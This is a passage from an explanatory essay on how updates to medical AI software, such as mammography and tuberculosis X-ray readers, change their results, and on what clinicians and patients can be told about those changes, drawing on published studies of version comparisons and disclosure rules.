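- the usual letter, with no mention of AI
- a letter that says the programme uses AI
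- a letter that also gives the current version's rates of missed cancers and false alarms
- a letter that adds how those rates have changed since the woman's last visit

The researchers would also offer half the women in each of the last three groups a reading without the software. They would record who attended, who accepted the offer and who came back for further tests after an abnormal result, and would telephone a sample of the women to find out what they had understood. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in attendance from 70 to 67 per cent, the trial would need about 3,800 women in each group it compared.

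Consent for the trial would be a problem, because asking women to join a study of AI notices would tell the first group about the AI. An ethics committee would have to let the researchers seek consent afterwards or not at all. The committee would also want to stop the trial early if a letter kept women away from screening.

The comparison between the last two letters matters most for devices that change. If women who learned of the update made the same choices as women who had only the current figures, programmes could keep their figures up to date and leave out the history. If more of them asked for a reading without the software after learning that false alarms had risen, the change would have affected a real decision, and the case for asking for consent again would be much stronger. If hardly anyone in any group chose differently but most were glad to have been told, that would favour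 notifying patients without asking for consent.

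## Whether anyone can say what an update changed

Two of the four letters in that trial would give error rates for the current version of the software, so the programme could send them only if somebody had measured those rates. Some women would also ask why the software now reads the same kind of scan differently, which is a much harder question that often nobody can answer.

### One mammogram, two scores

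Transpara, a commercial program that reads mammograms, scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an old and a new version on 117,709 past examinations from Norway's breast-screening programme. One of these examinations was from a 53-year-old woman with an invasive tumour four millimetres across. The old version scored her mammogram 5, which counts as low risk, and the new version scored the same images 10. Radiologists had already found her cancer, so neither score affected her care.

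Such a score is hard to explain even if the software never changes. A neural network can contain millions of numerical weights, and no doctor can trace through them why an image scored 10. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the score, and here they might have pointed to the tumour. That would explain the 10, but not why the old version gave the same tumour a 5. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls it update opacity when expert users cannot say why the current version and an earlier one give different outputs for the same input.

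A radiologist in this position cannot tell whether the new reading corrects a mistake or introduces one. The newer version is not always right. In Norway, it gave lower scores to 35 cancers that the old version had scored 10.

Larsen and colleagues looked for a pattern in the tumours and found "no obvious explanation" for the higher scores. The best clue was that 11 of 43 invasive cancers whose scores rose to 10 appeared as an asymmetry between the breasts, compared with 4 of 27 whose scores stayed below 10. The new version may be better at spotting asymmetries, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

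Doctors also change their minds, and they disagree with each other. For 23 of the 58 cancers whose scores rose to 10, only one of the two radiologists who first read the images had seen anything suspicious. Hatherley considers the objection that he holds software to a higher standard than people. He replies that a colleague can ask a radiologist why she changed her mind, and that one radiologist affects far fewer patients than one program. The point about scale is stronger, because a radiologist's account of her own reasoning may also be wrong.

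### Three remedies and their limits

Hatherley proposes three remedies for update opacity and finds problems with each. One is an explanation that compares versions, telling a doctor why a mammogram that scored 5 before the update now scores 10. Researchers have done little to build tools for this. Existing tools only approximate a model's reasoning, so a comparison would combine two approximations. These tools have also produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. Wu and colleagues cite a study of chest X-ray models trained on the same data with different random starting points and settings. The models' explanations disagreed up to two-thirds of the time, so a difference between two versions' explanations might mean very little.

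Hatherley also proposes an update card, a report that the maker revises with each version. It might list the new error rates, changes in the training data, known weaknesses, and whether the software now diagnoses a condition more readily. This is the most practical of his proposals, and close to what the FDA already recommends for labelling. He objects that a card describes the software in general and cannot explain a particular reading, that it could add to doctors' mental burden, and that a maker could hardly keep cards current for a device that changes every other day. The last objection hardly applies to locked devices, which makers update far less often.

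Makers could also choose updates that agree with the old version wherever it was right. Researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The published results for Fibresolve, the lung-scan software with two versions, imply that the first version was right about 222 of 300 patients and the second was still right about 220 of those 222, a compatibility of 99 per cent. If a score of 10 counts as the right answer for a cancer, Transpara's update kept 631 of the earlier version's 642 correct answers on cancers that screening had found, or 98 per cent.

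High compatibility means fewer surprises for radiologists who have learned when to trust the software. But it tends to limit how much an update can improve accuracy, and a maker can calculate it only where the right answer is known. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, which has no agreed definition or test. Compatibility also does not explain why an update changed a particular result. Knowing that such cases are rare would not tell the two patients whose cases Fibresolve's first version got right why the second version got them wrong.

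Hatherley thinks that, until something better exists, hospitals may often do best with models simple enough for users to follow. People disagree about whether simpler models are less accurate, and he considers that an empirical question.

### Which changes to report

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that a user can "say why" an output changed if she understands enough about the update to identify what matters, tell others and act on it. She may fail because nobody recorded the change, she cannot access the record, or it is too technical to use in the time she has. This standard is much looser than Hatherley's original definition, since a doctor could meet it by knowing what changed without knowing why. It also makes the problem easier to solve, because hospitals and manufacturers can improve records and notices even if nobody can explain a neural network.

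They find that many updates need no new assessment but still change how a doctor should use the device, and that the EU's AI Act does not settle which of these updates to report, or to whom. Engineers' monitoring systems can detect such changes, but they produce records for other engineers.

To fill the gap, Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule. The maker lists measurements that matter for the device, such as its accuracy and its resistance to attack, and records them when the device goes into use. It repeats them after each update and discloses the update if

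Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

where m₀ is the original set of measurements, mₜ the latest set, Δ the distance between them, and ε a threshold chosen for the setting. The simplest distance adds up all the differences. If sensitivity rose from 90 to 95 per cent and specificity fell from 90 to 82, the distance would be 13 points, and a threshold of 10 would require disclosure.

The rule catches a series of small changes that add up to a large one. But because it compares every update with the original version, a device that has crossed the threshold may trigger a notice at every later update, however trivial. If the next update moved sensitivity to 94 and specificity to 83, the distance from the original would still be 11 points, although users would have seen a change of only two points. Comparing each update with the version users last heard about would avoid this.

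Ferrario and Hatherley's example is software that advises emergency doctors where to treat stroke patients. After new scanner firmware alters the images, the maker retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the software now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients. The doctors would see a short banner warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with details one click away. The notice is sensible, but the rule would produce it only if the maker had measured results for older patients separately. They also describe fuller records for hospital managers and auditors, but no notice for patients.

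### An experiment with children's diabetes data

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) tested how different ways of updating a model affect individual predictions. The study used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes who wore glucose monitors. The model had to predict which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours.

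The team divided each of four datasets into six batches by date. They compared never retraining the model with retraining it on the latest batch alone, on a random subset of earlier data, or on all earlier data. They scored accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also measured the gap between two groups of children in the share of high-risk weeks that the model caught.

| Strategy | AUC | Gap by sex (points) | Gap by age | Gap by caregiver's education | Gap by household income |
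|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random subset | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All earlier data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on all earlier data, or on a random subset of it, improved accuracy and narrowed most of the gaps. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps, but in their averages that strategy had the smallest gap between boys and girls.

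Each retraining flipped between 0 and 7 per cent of predictions from high risk to low or the reverse, so an update could change up to 70 of every 1,000 weekly predictions. Predictions were unstable more often for older children (4.2 per cent) than younger ones (1.3 per cent), and for children from poorer households (5.4 per cent) than richer ones (3.6 per cent). Few children were affected, but overall accuracy did not always reveal the instability.

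The model was a logistic regression, which weights each of a patient's measurements and adds them up. Anyone with both versions could compare the weights and see which had changed, so there was little update opacity, but predictions still flipped. Simple models of the kind Hatherley recommends would make changes easier to explain but would not prevent them. A model with an AUC of 0.65 probably has many borderline cases, so a good diagnostic device's predictions might flip less often.

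### Measuring a change without explaining it

The Norwegian study did what a maker or a screening programme can do even if nobody can explain a single score. It counted the results of both versions on the same cancers:

| Cancers | Scored 10 by old version | Scored 10 by new version | Rose to 10 | Fell from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Found within two years after screening had missed them (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

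The update moved 47 of the 200 cancers across the threshold, although the totals in the second row barely changed. The published figures also imply that about 600 more examinations without cancer scored 10, roughly 13 for each extra cancer. A high score is not a recall for more tests, and Larsen and colleagues point out that the effect on recalls is still unknown.

Measurement can also be enough to correct a problem. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, tested software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using images from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive laboratory test. They first used an alert threshold that suited the old version. At that threshold, the new version flagged 17 more people with tuberculosis and 553 more without it, and specificity fell from 45.8 to 23.1 per cent. A clinic that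 installed the update without changing the threshold would have needed 36 per cent more laboratory tests.

This happened because the new version generally gave higher scores, with a median of 0.61 instead of 0.35. When the researchers raised the threshold to match, the two versions performed about equally well. They could do this without knowing why the scores had risen, but they needed X-rays with known answers, which most clinics would have to collect themselves.

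The team also compared the versions in eight groups defined by age, sex and history of tuberculosis. Accuracy improved clearly only for men aged 55 or over with a history of the disease, among whom the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.72. A doctor could tell a patient in that group that the update probably helps people like him, and tell other patients that it makes no known difference for them.

### How much makers publish

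Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give clinics little guidance on what has changed. Makers of laboratory tests for tuberculosis usually rename an improved product, whereas software keeps its name through many versions. The changes that affected accuracy came to light only because the people running screening programmes investigated. Outside researchers have provided some of the missing information. Before Codlin and colleagues' study, Qin, Barrett and colleagues had tested successive versions of two rival programs on 12,890 X-rays in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products* (2022).

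Some developers publish results for their updates, including the company behind Fibresolve. Its report shows that, among patients whose lung function was still good, each version detected only 11.8 per cent of those with the disease, so the update did not improve detection in the people who are hardest to diagnose. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not disclose the model's full design, but a patient can understand that figure without it. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a developer that updated its software twice during 15 months of monitoring and retested its accuracy each time.

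These examples may give too favourable a picture, since a company has less reason to publish a comparison in which its new version does worse. Public records suggest that they are also unusual. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 public summaries and found that 53 per cent gave no sample size and only 4.5 per cent described the patients' demographics. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covered 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that fewer than a fifth had summaries with complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Both reviews cover authorisations of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence of what makers publish after an update.

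Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are not the main reason for the lack of public information about updates, since only 16.7 per cent of the devices authorised in 2024 were reported to have one. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes similar findings for 2023 to 2025. Without a plan, a significant change leads to a new public summary, but that summary may not contain the error rates. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that new versions need new device identifiers, which would help a hospital trace a version but not judge how well it works.

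Results for particular groups of patients are even scarcer. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, found 545 studies testing them, of which 77 gave both the number of patients in a group and the results for that group. Manufacturers may have results they haven't published, but clinics can't share those with patients if they haven't seen them.

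### Which of the two a patient needs

Patients accept general anaesthetics although scientists still do not completely understand how they make people unconscious, just as patients accepted aspirin when nobody could fully explain it. An anaesthetist can still tell a patient which side effects are common and how rare the serious ones are. The judges in *Canterbury* asked doctors to disclose the likelihood and severity of harm, which they can do without knowing the mechanism.

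The same is true of an update. A woman deciding whether to accept a reading by new software needs to know how often it misses cancer and raises false alarms, if possible in people like her. Knowing which weights had changed would not help her decide. But an update can make the software's figures out of date overnight, which does not happen with an anaesthetic, so a maker that cannot explain its software has even more reason to measure the error rates of each version.

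If a radiologist also reads the scan, the patient needs to know how often the radiologist and the software together miss a cancer. She may not be able to learn this from even good figures for the software alone. Hatherley points out that better software does not guarantee better results from the people using it. To measure the combined miss rate, a hospital would have to follow its own patients after the update.

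If the software marks a spot on a patient's lung that it did not mark a year ago, before an update, she has reason to ask why. Her doctor can run last year's scan through the new version. If the new version marks the same spot, the spot was probably present a year ago and the update explains the difference. If it does not, the lung has more likely changed. A radiologist would still have to look at both scans, but neither the radiologist nor the patient would need an explanation of how the network works.

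Explanations are more useful to makers and regulators than to most patients. Makers and regulators might learn from one that a model relies on a misleading pattern before enough patients are harmed for the error rates to show it. Explanations would also help patients in groups too small for reliable figures if they were trustworthy, but at present they often aren't. If nobody has measured how well the new version works in people like a particular patient, her doctor can only tell her so, and she may reasonably ask for a second radiologist to read the scan.
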